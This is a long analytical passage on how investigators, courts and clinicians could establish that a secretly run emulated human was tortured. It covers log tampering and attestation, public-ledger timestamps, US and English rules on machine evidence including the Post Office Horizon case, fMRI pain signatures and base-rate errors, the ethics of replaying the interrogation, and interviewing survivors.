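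He could also avoid the log by moving the snapshot to a machine with no logging software. The official log would then be intact and properly timestamped but have no record of the interrogation. One countermeasure is to store snapshots only in encrypted form and give the key to an outside body, which releases it only to a machine whose chip attests that it runs the logging software. The outside body also keeps its own list of releases. This protection fails once anyone obtains a decrypted snapshot. Still, a human snapshot is so large, and running it fast would use so much electricity, that network records, storage invoices and power meters might reveal a run that the log omits.

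Attestation depends on the chip's key staying secret. Researchers have extracted such keys from commercial server chips by tapping the connection between processor and memory, which requires physical access. Anyone with the key can sign a false statement about which software was running. The agency has that access because the servers are in its own building, and a government might also be able to pressure a manufacturer. Attestation would therefore work well against one rogue employee but much less well against a state trying to hide what it did. This is a serious weakness in torture cases, because the Convention defines torture as requiring a public official's involvement.

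Computation on encrypted data would create a different problem, because a host could keep a complete and genuine log without knowing what it had hosted. Suppose someone wants a stranger's computer to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. She adds a secret 40 to the first and a secret 60 to the second. The computer adds 45 and 67 and returns 112, and she subtracts 100 to get 12. Fully homomorphic encryption uses much harder mathematics to allow multiplication as well, and therefore any calculation. An officer could in principle rent servers from an innocent company and run an encrypted copy on them, and the company's log would contain only encrypted numbers.

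For now, this takes too much computation for anything as large as a brain. A related technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, hides the program as well as the data. It would run about ten billion times slower by one informal estimate, so a second of the copy's life would take more than 300 years. Future methods could need far less computation. But a ban would also take away techniques that could stop an operator from reading or editing an emulated person against her will.

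### Emulated people who refuse to run without a public ledger

All these measures rely on the operator's cooperation or on the hardware. People who discuss the security of emulated minds have proposed giving the emulated person some control. She would insist on read and write access to a public timestamped ledger, such as a blockchain, and refuse to continue without it.

A blockchain is a hash chain of blocks that many independent computers maintain. Under the proposal, the emulated person posts a message and waits for the network to add more blocks after it. An operator could show her an old version of the ledger, but he would have to make the later blocks himself. On ledgers that use proof of work, each block requires a large amount of computation, so a convincing fake would be hard to produce. She could also estimate how fast she was running by posting regularly and comparing the ledger's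 timestamps with her own sense of time.

She could also post a hash of her current state with a pointer to her previous post. If she then found more posts in her name than she had agreed to, she would know that other copies were running and could refuse to go on. This could limit copies with different experiences, such as one at home and one under interrogation, but not exact copies that receive identical inputs, because they would all produce the same post.

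The posts would also be useful evidence. Suppose the copy in the invented case had posted once per day of her own time. At 100 times normal speed, a post would have appeared every 14.4 minutes, for a total of 300 over the 72 hours. Deleting her would not remove the posts, so an investigator could count them and work out her speed without seeing the agency's log.

There are strong objections to relying on a software person to refuse to run without the ledger. She cannot stop her own neurons, so software around her would have to pause her when the ledger is missing. An operator who can edit her code could remove that software unless encryption or obfuscation protects it, which would again require an enormous amount of computation. He could also save a snapshot of her and repeatedly try different inputs on it until one version of her stopped being cautious. A wealthy state might pay for the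 fake blocks.

Refusal also leaves her with poor choices. If the officer cuts off the ledger, she can keep running alone, which amounts to solitary confinement, or pause and hope that someone restarts her. He may delete her once she is of no use to him. Supporters reply that an operator who expects a refusal has no reason to start a copy. That reply is persuasive if the officer wants a passphrase, but not if he wants to make her suffer.

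Stricter versions would also prevent anyone from running an old snapshot, since the software could not distinguish a rescue from an abuse. The surviving woman exists only because the agency restored her from an old snapshot. A rule that protected her from secret copying would have left her dead unless it included an exception for genuine loss, which the operator could then try to exploit. The ledger looks doubtful as protection but more promising as evidence, because even a copy who could not refuse to run might manage to post once before the officer cut her off.

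### Seizing the log and proving that nobody changed it afterwards

In ordinary digital cases, investigators secure the machines, copy the storage without writing to it, and calculate hashes of the original and the copy. They also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each item, when, and why. If the hash at trial matches the hash at seizure, nobody changed the data in between, but the agency could still have changed it before the investigators arrived.

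If the emulation is still running when investigators arrive, cutting the power may destroy her, but leaving the machine alone may allow the officer to delete her remotely. The safest course is probably to pause her and save a snapshot before moving any equipment. In the invented case, investigators would arrive after the deletion. They should then immediately stop all writing to the disks, because deleting a file often only marks its space as free, and parts of her snapshot may survive until something overwrites them.

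At one gigabyte per second, copying a human snapshot of one to three petabytes could take about 12 to 35 days, so investigators would probably seize the storage itself. The log of a text-only interrogation would be far smaller, and they could copy and hash it the same day.

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations sets out standards for material that anyone can obtain, mostly online. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it for investigators of international crimes and human rights violations. When an investigator following the protocol collects a web page, she saves its address, its code, an image of it and the time of collection, and calculates a hash of what she saved. She then examines the source, the technical data and the content, because a perfectly preserved item can still be false.

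The Protocol would apply to any hashes the agency had published, to posts on a public ledger, and to log extracts that a whistleblower had put online. It would not govern a raid on the agency's servers, which are not open sources. The anonymous message to the surviving woman was also private, but she should still follow the Protocol's practice of keeping the original file with its technical data and recording when and how it arrived.

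### How American courts admit machine records

US federal courts ask whether a machine record is what its proponent claims and whether it is reliable. The first question is authentication. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Under Rule 901(b)(9), that party can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result.

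Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate from a qualified person can replace the live witness. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies of electronic data, which examiners normally verify by matching hashes. A prosecutor in the invented case could easily certify that her copy of the log matches the seized disk. Certifying the logging system would be harder, because the people who know it best work for the agency. She would probably need an independent engineer with access to the code.

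A certificate does not settle whether the log is accurate. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the other side can still object that certified output is unreliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a suggestion to abolish that provision on the ground that it confuses authenticity with reliability. The committee's reporter warned that abolition might make simple machine evidence harder to authenticate, and that could well include a plain execution log.

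If an expert relies on a machine's output, Rule 702 requires the party calling her to show that her methods are probably reliable. The rule does not clearly apply if no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, testimony that no evidence rule directly forbids.

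The committee proposed Rule 707 to fill that gap. The version it published in August 2025 required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the Rule 702 tests, even when no expert presented it, if the same evidence would count as expert opinion from a human witness. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the main objections. The American Association for Justice feared that judges would apply the higher standard to routine material such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that poor litigants might be unable to pay for technical experts. The rule also would not have helped with suspected fakes, because it covered evidence only when the party offering it admitted that a machine had generated it.

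In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal but did not advance it. Furman's draft applies to "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain it and would have to notify the other side. In the accompanying note, judges are asked to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether outsiders can reproduce or audit its output.

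Rule 707 is not law, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years away at the earliest. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who met the committee on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software use. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

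The revised draft would probably not cover an execution log, since recording that someone typed a command involves no prediction or decision. It would cover a program that read the copy's saved brain state and estimated how much pain she was in. The prosecutor would then have to show that the program works on emulations, but nobody has had an emulation to test it on.

The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve. Suppose a whistleblower leaks part of the log and the agency claims that an AI system fabricated it. Under the draft, the agency would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. If it did, the prosecutor would have to show that the leaked part is more likely than not authentic, a higher threshold than Rule 901(a) sets. A match with an outside timestamp would make that fairly easy to show.

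The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so a forged log typed by hand would fall under the old, lower threshold. That distinction makes little sense for text, which is easy to forge either way. The committee is in no hurry, partly because challenges are still rare. Baker Botts notes that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with one.

### What happened when English courts presumed that computers were right

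In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the statement inaccurate. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. From 2000, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). If the defendant could show that the software might have been faulty, the party relying on it had to prove that it was not.

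The Post Office had supported the change. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* quotes the Post Office's criminal lawyers, who had called the old rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system for all its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office accused the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, of taking the money.

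Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six sub-postmasters and staff a year. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, or over 40 a year. Many of the alleged shortfalls had never existed. The Post Office knew of faults in Horizon that sub-postmasters could not see from the counter, but it did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Without that evidence, defendants could not rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly. In 2019, in a group action by sub-postmasters, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash the remaining convictions.

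According to the barrister Paul Marshall, the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are obvious to the user and that most come from the user's own mistakes. An emulated prisoner would be even less able than a sub-postmaster to notice an error, because she would see only what the operator sent her. The surviving woman was not running when the agency's software wrote the entries.

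If an English court applied the presumption to the agency's log, it would treat a log with no entry for that weekend as accurate until the woman produced some reason to doubt it, and she would have to look for that reason in the agency's own systems. The agency might also produce a log that names a junior officer, and the court would presume that log was accurate too. He would then be in a similar position to the sub-postmasters, whom the Post Office prosecuted using its own records. A fair rule would require whoever relies on the log to prove that the system worked, and would give the other side access to the system's error reports.

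Tamper-evident logging would not have protected the sub-postmasters from false figures that Horizon itself produced, because a hash chain would only have proved that nobody had altered those figures afterwards. The sub-postmasters needed the known faults disclosed and the software independently examined, and an accused officer or a surviving copy would need the same.

From January to April 2025, the UK government asked for views on replacing the presumption. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because the police and courts now also use AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities. Computer Weekly reported that the presumption was still in force at the end of 2025, and Keir Starmer's government, which had opened the review, left office in 2026. Compensation has moved faster, and in May 2026 the Department for Business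 & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* reported that the main scheme had paid more than £940 million to over 11,000 claimants.

The review proposed to reform the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, not evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. An execution log could fit either category. The agency would call it a plain record of commands, but its step counts, times and account names all come from software that may contain bugs. A reformed rule should cover execution logs too, because Horizon's accounts were also supposed to be a plain record of what sub-postmasters had sold and banked.

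## Reading pain and lasting harm from internal state records

A record of activity in the copy's emulated brain might show how the treatment felt to her, which the execution log cannot. Neuroscientists have tried for years to measure pain from brain scans, and their results are the best available guide to what an expert could learn from such a record.

### A pattern of brain activity that tracks pain

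Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues used it to look for a pattern that could show how much pain a person was in. They ran four studies with 114 healthy volunteers in total.

In the first study, researchers scanned 20 people while heating their left forearms for ten seconds at a time, at levels from harmless warmth to clear pain. The volunteers rated each trial. A machine-learning program then gave each small block of brain tissue in the relevant regions a weight, positive if more activity there predicted more pain and negative if it predicted less. The full set of weights is the signature. To apply it to a new scan, researchers multiply the activity in each block by its weight and add up the results. For example,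 if there were only three blocks, with weights of 2, 1 and −1 and activity of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the score would be 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.1, or 1.5. The threshold that best separated pain from harmless warmth in the first study was 1.40, so this scan would count as showing pain.

The researchers tested the signature on each volunteer using weights learned only from the others. Its predictions of pain were off by about one point on a nine-point scale. It detected at least 94% of painful conditions (sensitivity) and correctly cleared at least 94% of painless ones (specificity), which were harmless warmth, waiting for the painful heat and recalling it afterwards. When the researchers compared scans of the same person in a painful and a painless condition, the painful condition always had the higher score.

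The second study reached 93% on both measures with 33 new people and a different scanner. In the fourth study, 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, and the signature response fell by 53% at the highest dose. It fell just as much when they did not know they were getting the drug.

The third study matters most for the invented case. Its 40 volunteers had recently gone through a break-up and still felt rejected. In the scanner they received painful heat and also looked at photographs of the former partner and a close friend. The signature separated heat from rejection with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity. But it distinguished the former partner from the friend no better than chance, although the volunteers reported that the former partner's photograph upset them.

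That is a good result for a test of physical pain, but it also means the signature would probably miss the suffering of someone held alone for 300 days. If the officer's lawyer produced a low score from the copy's records, it would show at most that she had not felt physical pain, such as the pain of a burn.

### How the signature performed in later tests

Han, Ashar and colleagues (2021) pooled eight studies with 295 participants in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based Neurologic Pain Signature*. The signature was very good at separating one person's more painful moments from her less painful ones (effect size 1.45), but much worse at identifying which people reported more pain than others (0.49). An expert should therefore compare a victim's records with her own from other times wherever possible, rather than with those of others.

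Single events are also hard to read. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* combined the signature with a second one and found that together they explained about 26% of the variation in ratings of single trials. Averaging 25 trials with similar ratings raised the figure to 89%.

The signature also responds to pain other than heat on the arm. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* analysed studies of stomach, rectal and gullet pain or discomfort, and the signature correctly identified the more unpleasant of two conditions for 87% to 100% of participants. But the kind of pain affects the score. *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants*, from 2025, matched heat and pressure for how painful they felt, and intense heat still produced the greatest response. A given score therefore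 does not correspond to a fixed amount of suffering. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that the existing signatures could not predict how people's faces showed pain, so each signature probably captures only part of what happens when someone is hurt.

### Reading a feeling off activity that has several causes

Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for concluding that a person is in pain because their brain shows activity that often accompanies pain. That activity may also have other causes, so the conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that the activity seldom occurs without pain.

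Researchers used to infer pain from activity in a group of brain regions they called the "pain matrix", which includes the thalamus, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* reports that some of them concluded from such activity that minimally conscious patients can feel pain. A 2026 review, *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, explains that this inference is unsafe because the same regions respond to things that are merely new, expected or attention-grabbing.

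In *The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of two people born unable to feel pain and four ordinary people while pricking their hands with a pin. Health Imaging reports that the four rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average and the other two felt none. The pain matrix still responded in both groups. In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, Wager objected that the researchers should have measured how activity changed as the stimulus grew stronger, and compared that change between the groups. He accepted that the regions may not be specific to pain, but argued that certain patterns of activity within them are.

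The opposite mistake is to conclude that someone felt no pain because the brain regions usually involved in pain were inactive. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost most of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides. The patient's reports, facial expressions, voice and reflexes all indicated normal and sometimes excessive pain. An operator who deleted those regions from an emulation therefore could not safely claim that it was unable to feel pain.

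Wager's signature has the same weakness as the pain matrix, but to a lesser degree, as expected of a measure that uses patterns. Earlier studies had found that it hardly responded to rejection, unpleasant pictures or the sight of someone else in pain. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* (Harrison, Hayen and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 40 people as they breathed against a resistance, waited for the resistance to begin, or tapped their fingers against their thumb. The signature responded to all three, and it responded to breathlessness and waiting again in a second group of 19 people. The volunteers received no painful stimulus, so the study can't show how these responses compare with responses to pain.

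Confusing pain with breathlessness might not trouble a court much, because half-drowning a prisoner is also torture. Confusing pain with finger-tapping is more serious, because if harmless movement can raise the score, an expert has to know what the person was doing when it was recorded to interpret it.

### Why a positive reading may still be weak evidence

Even a test that is right 94% of the time can mislead, because how reliable a positive result is also depends on how common pain was in the moments tested. Suppose an expert applies a test with 94% sensitivity and 94% specificity to 1,000 recorded moments, and the emulated person was in pain in 100 of them.

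| | In pain | Not in pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reading | 94 | 54 | 148 |
| Negative reading | 6 | 846 | 852 |

Of the 148 positive readings, 94 are correct, so a positive reading has about a 64% chance of being right. A negative reading is much more reliable, as only 6 of 852 are wrong. If she were in pain half the time, a positive reading would be right 94% of the time.

A larger share of the positive readings would be wrong if the alternative to physical pain resembled it. The signature distinguished pain from rejection with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity. At those rates, the same 1,000 moments would produce 85 true alarms and 243 false ones, so only 26% of the positive readings would be correct.

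The 10% starting figure has to come from other evidence, such as a log entry showing that the operator sent signals into the pain pathways. An expert should state which starting figure she used and why, so that the court does not count the log entry twice, once in that figure and again as separate evidence.

Taking more readings would probably not solve the problem, even though a complete record would contain millions of moments. Two positive readings would raise the chance of pain from 10% to about 96% if their errors were independent, but they probably would not be. Averaging removes random noise, but not an error caused by something other than pain that consistently raises the score. If the score was high because the person was tapping her fingers, it would stay high for as long as she tapped.

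### Brain scans as evidence of pain in court

In 2015 an American state trial court admitted fMRI-based testimony as evidence that someone was in pain. The court did not publish its judgment, so it set no precedent. Brain imaging specialists criticised the grounds for admitting the testimony. The International Association for the Study of Pain set up a task force the same year. Its 2017 report, *Brain imaging tests for chronic pain* (Davis, Flor and colleagues), concluded that courts should not use scans as a "pain lie detector", whether to support or dispute a claim of chronic pain.

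The task force's main reason was that pain is an experience, so a scan can only support an inference about it, and an honest report from the patient remains the best evidence. Nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, can continue in an anaesthetised patient who feels nothing. Davis and colleagues set out seven criteria for any brain measure of pain. Researchers must define it precisely, show that it works on individuals, validate the procedure, build in checks that catch bad data and faking, establish how often it is right, confirm it with other methods, and show that it applies to the kind of person and conditions being examined. No measure had yet met all seven. The task force thought that courts should exclude a test whose predictive value nobody had established, though some had already admitted such tests.

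Lasting pain is harder to detect in a brain scan than the pain of a burn on the arm, because it may hardly vary during the scan, which leaves nothing to compare it with. *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* (2025) tried to recognise conditions such as fibromyalgia from the connections between brain regions. Given one patient and one person without the condition, its models would pick out the patient 64% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

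The task force was considering claimants who can speak for themselves, and it worried that insurers would use scans to contradict them. The deleted copy can't report anything, so a court would have more reason to consider other evidence of what she felt. Davis and colleagues list people who cannot communicate among those a future test might help, but the need for a test does not make it more accurate.

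### What access to the whole brain would add

A scanner measures brain activity indirectly, through blood flow, in blocks that contain very many neurons. Caffeine, age and disease all affect the signal. In an emulation, an expert could in principle read the state of each emulated neuron directly at each step, and see whether activity began in the emulated nerves that signal injury or somewhere else.

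She could not apply Wager's signature directly to those numbers. The emulation might have no blood vessels, so she would have to calculate what a scanner would have shown, and Davis and colleagues note that scientists don't fully understand how neurons' activity produces the fMRI signal. Even if she could calculate it, the signature might not fit an emulated brain. Researchers face a similar difficulty with babies, who cannot rate their pain. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* points out that painful stimuli activate some brain regions only in infants and others only in adults.

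A better approach would be to develop a signature from emulated people who volunteer for mild pain, rate it, and let researchers record their complete states. This would repeat Wager's first study with far better data. It would still rely on the volunteers' ratings, which someone who doubts that emulations feel anything would attribute to software copying a human's answers. The resulting test could show a court that the copy's brain was in the state that goes with reports of severe pain. The court would need separate expert evidence on sentience to decide whether anyone felt that state.

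Recent research on language models, the AI systems that generate text, suggests another method. Researchers can find an internal pattern for an emotion such as fear by recording a model's activity while it processes frightening text and subtracting its activity on neutral text. They can then strengthen the pattern artificially and see whether the model's output becomes more fearful. If it does, that is stronger evidence than correlation, because it shows that the pattern helps to cause the behaviour.

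The technique would carry over to emulations more easily than the findings. A language model learns about fear from what people have written, so a fear pattern may represent only the idea of fear, as when a novelist thinks about a terrified character without being terrified. An emulation copies the brain structures that produced fear in the original person, so the same pattern would be better evidence that the emulation is afraid. But the best way to validate the test would be to strengthen the pattern in an emulated person, which might frighten her badly and could itself be abuse.

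### Comparing snapshots from before and after

A scar is evidence of an injury long after the pain has stopped. An emulation's nearest equivalent is a lasting change in the strength of her synapses, such as one that stores a memory or makes her panic at the sight of a text prompt. An expert could list every such change by comparing snapshots from before and after an alleged event.

Most of the changes on the list would be irrelevant, because brains change constantly. To find what the event did, the expert would need a third snapshot from an ordinary period of similar length, or records of other emulated people. Suppose 4% of the person's synapses change noticeably in an uneventful month and 7% change in the month of the alleged torture. Torture might explain the extra 3%, but so might a new job or a bereavement. She would then check whether the location of the extra changes, for example in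 circuits that control fear or sleep, matches the alleged treatment. She would still have to learn what those changes do, and the weak results for chronic pain suggest that lasting harm would be hard to recognise even with good data.

The total amount of change could help answer the simpler question of how fast the copy ran. If she ran at 100 times normal speed for three days, she would have 300 days' worth of new memories and other changes. If a late snapshot of her turned up, an expert could compare the amount of change in it with the speed recorded in the log. Even a rough method could distinguish three days of change from 300.

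Snapshots taken in between would help date the harm. If a fear response is absent from the snapshot of her tenth day alone but present in the one from her twentieth, it developed between those days. Doctors can seldom date a psychological injury so closely just by examining the patient.

The access that makes these readings possible also lets an operator tamper with the evidence. The officer can restore the woman's brain to its state before the interrogation, which a torturer can't do with scarred skin. Comparing snapshots of the surviving woman would then reveal nothing about the interrogation.

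Someone could insert false memories into an emulation to frame its operator. A crude edit might be detectable, because learning usually changes many connections through activity over time, so a block of synapses that all changed within one step would look suspicious. A skilled forger could instead run the emulation through a false experience and produce natural-looking changes. The expert's opinion therefore depends on whether the stored states are authentic, which hashes and outside timestamps can help to establish.

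### Watching for outward signs of abuse

If the states themselves are unavailable, an investigator might look at behaviour. In *Vulnerable digital minds*, the independent researcher Soenke Ziesche (2025) proposes software to monitor all digital minds, a category that includes emulations and possibly other AI systems. The software would use anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal activity, and sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotional tone of text. He also suggests looking for indirect signs, including unusual behaviour, changes in how a mind communicates, inconsistent decisions, worse performance and unexplained errors.

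The proposal is one paragraph in a draft, and Ziesche reports no test of it. Each sign has many innocent causes. A software update could produce errors, and someone who has just lost a friend might write gloomy messages and make poor decisions. On the Istanbul Protocol's five-step scale, such findings would rarely rate higher than "consistent with" abuse.

Monitoring large numbers of emulated people would also bring back the base-rate problem in a severe form. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 are being abused and the monitor has the 94% sensitivity and specificity of the earlier example, which is generous. It would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 600 people who were not being abused, so roughly one alarm in 65 would be genuine.

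An alarm of that quality could still justify talking to the person confidentially or inspecting her log. In the invented case, the copy's written replies might show a marked decline over 300 days, if the log kept them. But the officer started the copy in secret, and the monitor would have to run where he could not switch it off.

### Running the interrogation again

The officer deleted the copy, but it may still be possible to recreate her. If the agency still has the snapshot he started from, the emulation software and a full record of his inputs, an investigator could run the whole interrogation again. The inputs were only text, so they would fit on a memory stick. On the same machine at the same speed, the replay would take 72 hours.

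An exact replay has to deliver each of the officer's messages at the same step as before. If the software uses random numbers, the investigator also needs the starting value that generated them. The order in which parallel processors add up numbers can matter too, because rounding can change the last digit of the result. In a brain, that tiny difference might grow until the replayed copy gives different answers.

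If the replay works, it is a strong check on the log. If the officer had lowered the recorded speed to hide how long she was isolated, the replayed copy would spend far less time alone, and her later replies would probably differ from those in the log. To make the false log consistent, he would have had to run another copy under the milder conditions and record her replies instead. A match would show that the recorded session could have happened as the log describes, but not that it was the only session that weekend.

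Replay could also supply the internal states that nobody saved. Storing a complete record of the copy's 300 days is probably impractical. The forum post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* estimates that storing one byte per synapse takes about 120 terabytes for each step, or 120 petabytes per second of the person's life if each step is a millisecond long. At that rate, 300 days would fill about three trillion terabytes. Keeping only the starting snapshot and the inputs, then recalculating the rest when someone needs it, would take far less storage.

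But the replay would give an expert only the states that a complete record would have contained, and she would still face the difficulties of reverse inference when interpreting them. Obtaining those states might also require putting a woman through 300 days of isolation.

### Whether a replay would hurt someone again

Philosophers disagree about whether exactly repeating a computation produces another experience. In a 2006 paper on duplicated brains, Nick Bostrom calls the two positions Duplication and Unification. If two brains go through exactly the same states, there are two experiences according to Duplication, but one experience with two physical bases according to Unification. Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification is right, replaying the interrogation adds no suffering to what the officer already caused.

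Unification has consequences that few people would accept. An operator who had tortured one copy could torture a thousand more in exactly the same way without making his offence any worse. And if the universe is so large that every possible human experience already occurs somewhere, nobody could ever increase the amount of suffering by torturing anyone. Supporters could reply that the second case only shows how strange such a universe would be, and that courts don't need to settle it.

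The forum post describes five cases. In the first, someone scans a man's brain, tortures him and then restores him so that no trace remains. In the second, a computer runs an emulation of him being tortured. In the third, the computer has saved every step of that run and loads the steps back into memory one after another, without calculating anything. The fourth is the same, except that the saved steps are encrypted and the key is lost. In the fifth, the key was random and as long as the data, so the computer is in effect writing random numbers to memory. The writer is sure that the first case is wrong and the last is harmless, but cannot say where the change occurs.

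Several of the replies put the boundary between the second case and the third. In their view, a mind has to be calculated, with each state causing the next, and copying old results from a disk calculates nothing, so any suffering took place during the original run. One commenter is confident that every process that computes the man's brain states during torture involves him being tortured, however the computer represents them. That commenter is inclined to count repeated computations as separate events whose wrongness adds up, but has conflicting intuitions. Another suspects that looking up large precomputed chunks of brain activity adds no experience, while looking up the behaviour of single neurons probably does, which would make the boundary gradual.

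Drawing the line at calculation is open to an objection. Unlike a recording, a running program could have responded differently to different inputs. But in an exact replay the inputs never differ, so the code for handling other inputs never runs, and it is odd to suppose that unused code determines whether someone suffers. One commenter concludes that something must be wrong with the theory that the right computation is enough for a mind. Someone who gives up that theory has less reason to fear a replay, but also less reason to think the officer hurt anyone in the first place.

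Another commenter suggests asking what you would expect if you were the person concerned. Suppose the surviving woman learns on Monday that an investigator will start a replay from her old snapshot on Tuesday. The person in the replay will remember her whole life up to that snapshot and will then find herself alone with a line of text. Being told that someone had been through exactly the same thing before would not comfort her much.

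Even a modest chance that Duplication is true should rule out a full replay, unless the evidence is vital and cannot be obtained any other way. If Duplication is true, the replay inflicts 300 days of solitary confinement on somebody, whereas if Unification is true, an investigator who avoids the replay loses only some evidence. Unification also applies only to exact repeats. If an investigator pauses to ask a question, or a rounding difference changes a thought, the person in the replay has experiences that nobody has had before.

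The law may forbid the replay altogether. An official who ran it would be acting on purpose, to obtain information, with severe suffering as a foreseeable result. Those are the elements of torture under the Convention, which allows no exceptional circumstances to justify it. The official could argue that a court order makes the replay lawful, but the Convention exempts only suffering from lawful sanctions, such as punishment for a crime, and the copy has committed no crime.

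The one real argument for an exact replay is that it would recreate somebody with all the memories of the person the officer destroyed, and the investigators could then release her. Whether she would be the original victim or a second person with the same history is again disputed. In either case, deleting her when the replay ended would repeat what the officer did.

Analysing stored states avoids most of this. An expert can calculate a signature score from saved voltages, or compare two snapshots, without computing the emulation's next step. If a mind has to be calculated to exist, nobody feels anything during the analysis. The limits are practical, because a single snapshot shows one moment and pain unfolds over time. Daily snapshots of the copy throughout her life would have taken 300 to 900 petabytes, which is expensive but not absurd, and would have shown how her brain changed during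 her isolation without anyone running her again.

If only a few snapshots survive, an investigator might want to run one for a few seconds to see how the activity develops. Even a run that short would put the person back into the interrogation. The investigator should first learn all they can from the stored states, then choose the shortest run that could answer a specific question and arrange in advance for the person's release.

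## Taking and testing the victim's testimony

Interviewing a survivor is far less drastic than rerunning the interrogation, though a careless interview can hurt her too. The invented case may have two witnesses. The surviving woman remembers nothing of the isolation. The deleted copy could describe it from memory, but only if investigators find a late snapshot of her and decide to restart her.

### How investigators take an account

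An interviewer who follows the Istanbul Protocol begins by building trust. She talks about family and other ordinary matters and tells the survivor that he can take a break or leave. She does not press him about the torture before he is ready. OHCHR also recommends a room that does not resemble the place of interrogation.

The interviewer should ask mostly open questions, such as "Tell me what happened", because people then give more information and get more of it right. She can then ask who, where or when. She keeps closed questions for small points, such as which of two events came first, because a rapid series of them produces short, less accurate answers and may remind the survivor of being interrogated. She also avoids leading questions, because people tend to give the answer they think the interviewer wants. For example, she asks "What happened after you woke up?" rather than "How long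 did he keep you alone?", which assumes the survivor was isolated.

Asking the victim what he could see, hear and smell at the time often helps him recall further accurate details, even after a long delay. Sketching the room or drawing a timeline can also help. The interviewer should tell him to say when he is unsure.

Recalling torture can bring back the original reactions, which clinicians call retraumatisation. Survivors may panic, go numb, withdraw or become angry, and the effects can last for days or weeks. Letting them control how they tell their story reduces the risk. If they become distressed, the interviewer can pause, move to an easier subject and arrange care afterwards.

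Under these rules, investigators who restart the deleted copy should let her hear voices and see faces, because typed questions would recreate the interrogation, in which her only contact was a line of text. They should also run her at normal speed. At 100 times normal speed, an interviewer who stopped for a minute to find a document would leave her alone for another hour and forty minutes.

Privacy is also harder to provide. OHCHR tells interviewers in prisons to consider whether there are hidden cameras, microphones or one-way mirrors. No interview on the agency's own servers could be private, because the operator could record every word. He could also restore an earlier snapshot of her if he disliked what she said. Investigators would have to move her to independent hardware before interviewing her.

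### Why honest accounts vary, and who decides whether to believe them

Torture damages the victim's memory of it. The victim may have been blindfolded, drugged or unconscious for part of the time. Extreme fear interferes with storing memories, and shame or distrust may stop the victim from telling what he does remember. Survivors generally recall the central events better than the surroundings and are especially poor at recalling dates and numbers. They may also confuse one episode with another or be unable to say where a piece of information came from, which psychologists call source-monitoring errors. Honest accounts given at different times therefore differ, and a lack of detail is not a sign of lying.

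When someone has suffered many similar sessions, the interviewer asks about the first, the last or one that stands out. The deleted copy went through 300 days of almost the same treatment. If she said it lasted "about six months", the error should not count against her, since she had no calendar and a genuine log can supply the figure.

Clinicians still have to take inconsistencies seriously. They ask the survivor to explain them and look for other evidence. OHCHR distinguishes internal from external consistency. Internal consistency is how well the parts of one case fit together, such as nightmares that replay the alleged events and began soon after them. External consistency is how well the case fits what is known from elsewhere, such as a correct description of a particular prison's cells. Some people invent or exaggerate torture, but OHCHR points out that inventing it convincingly requires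 detailed knowledge of trauma symptoms, which few people have.

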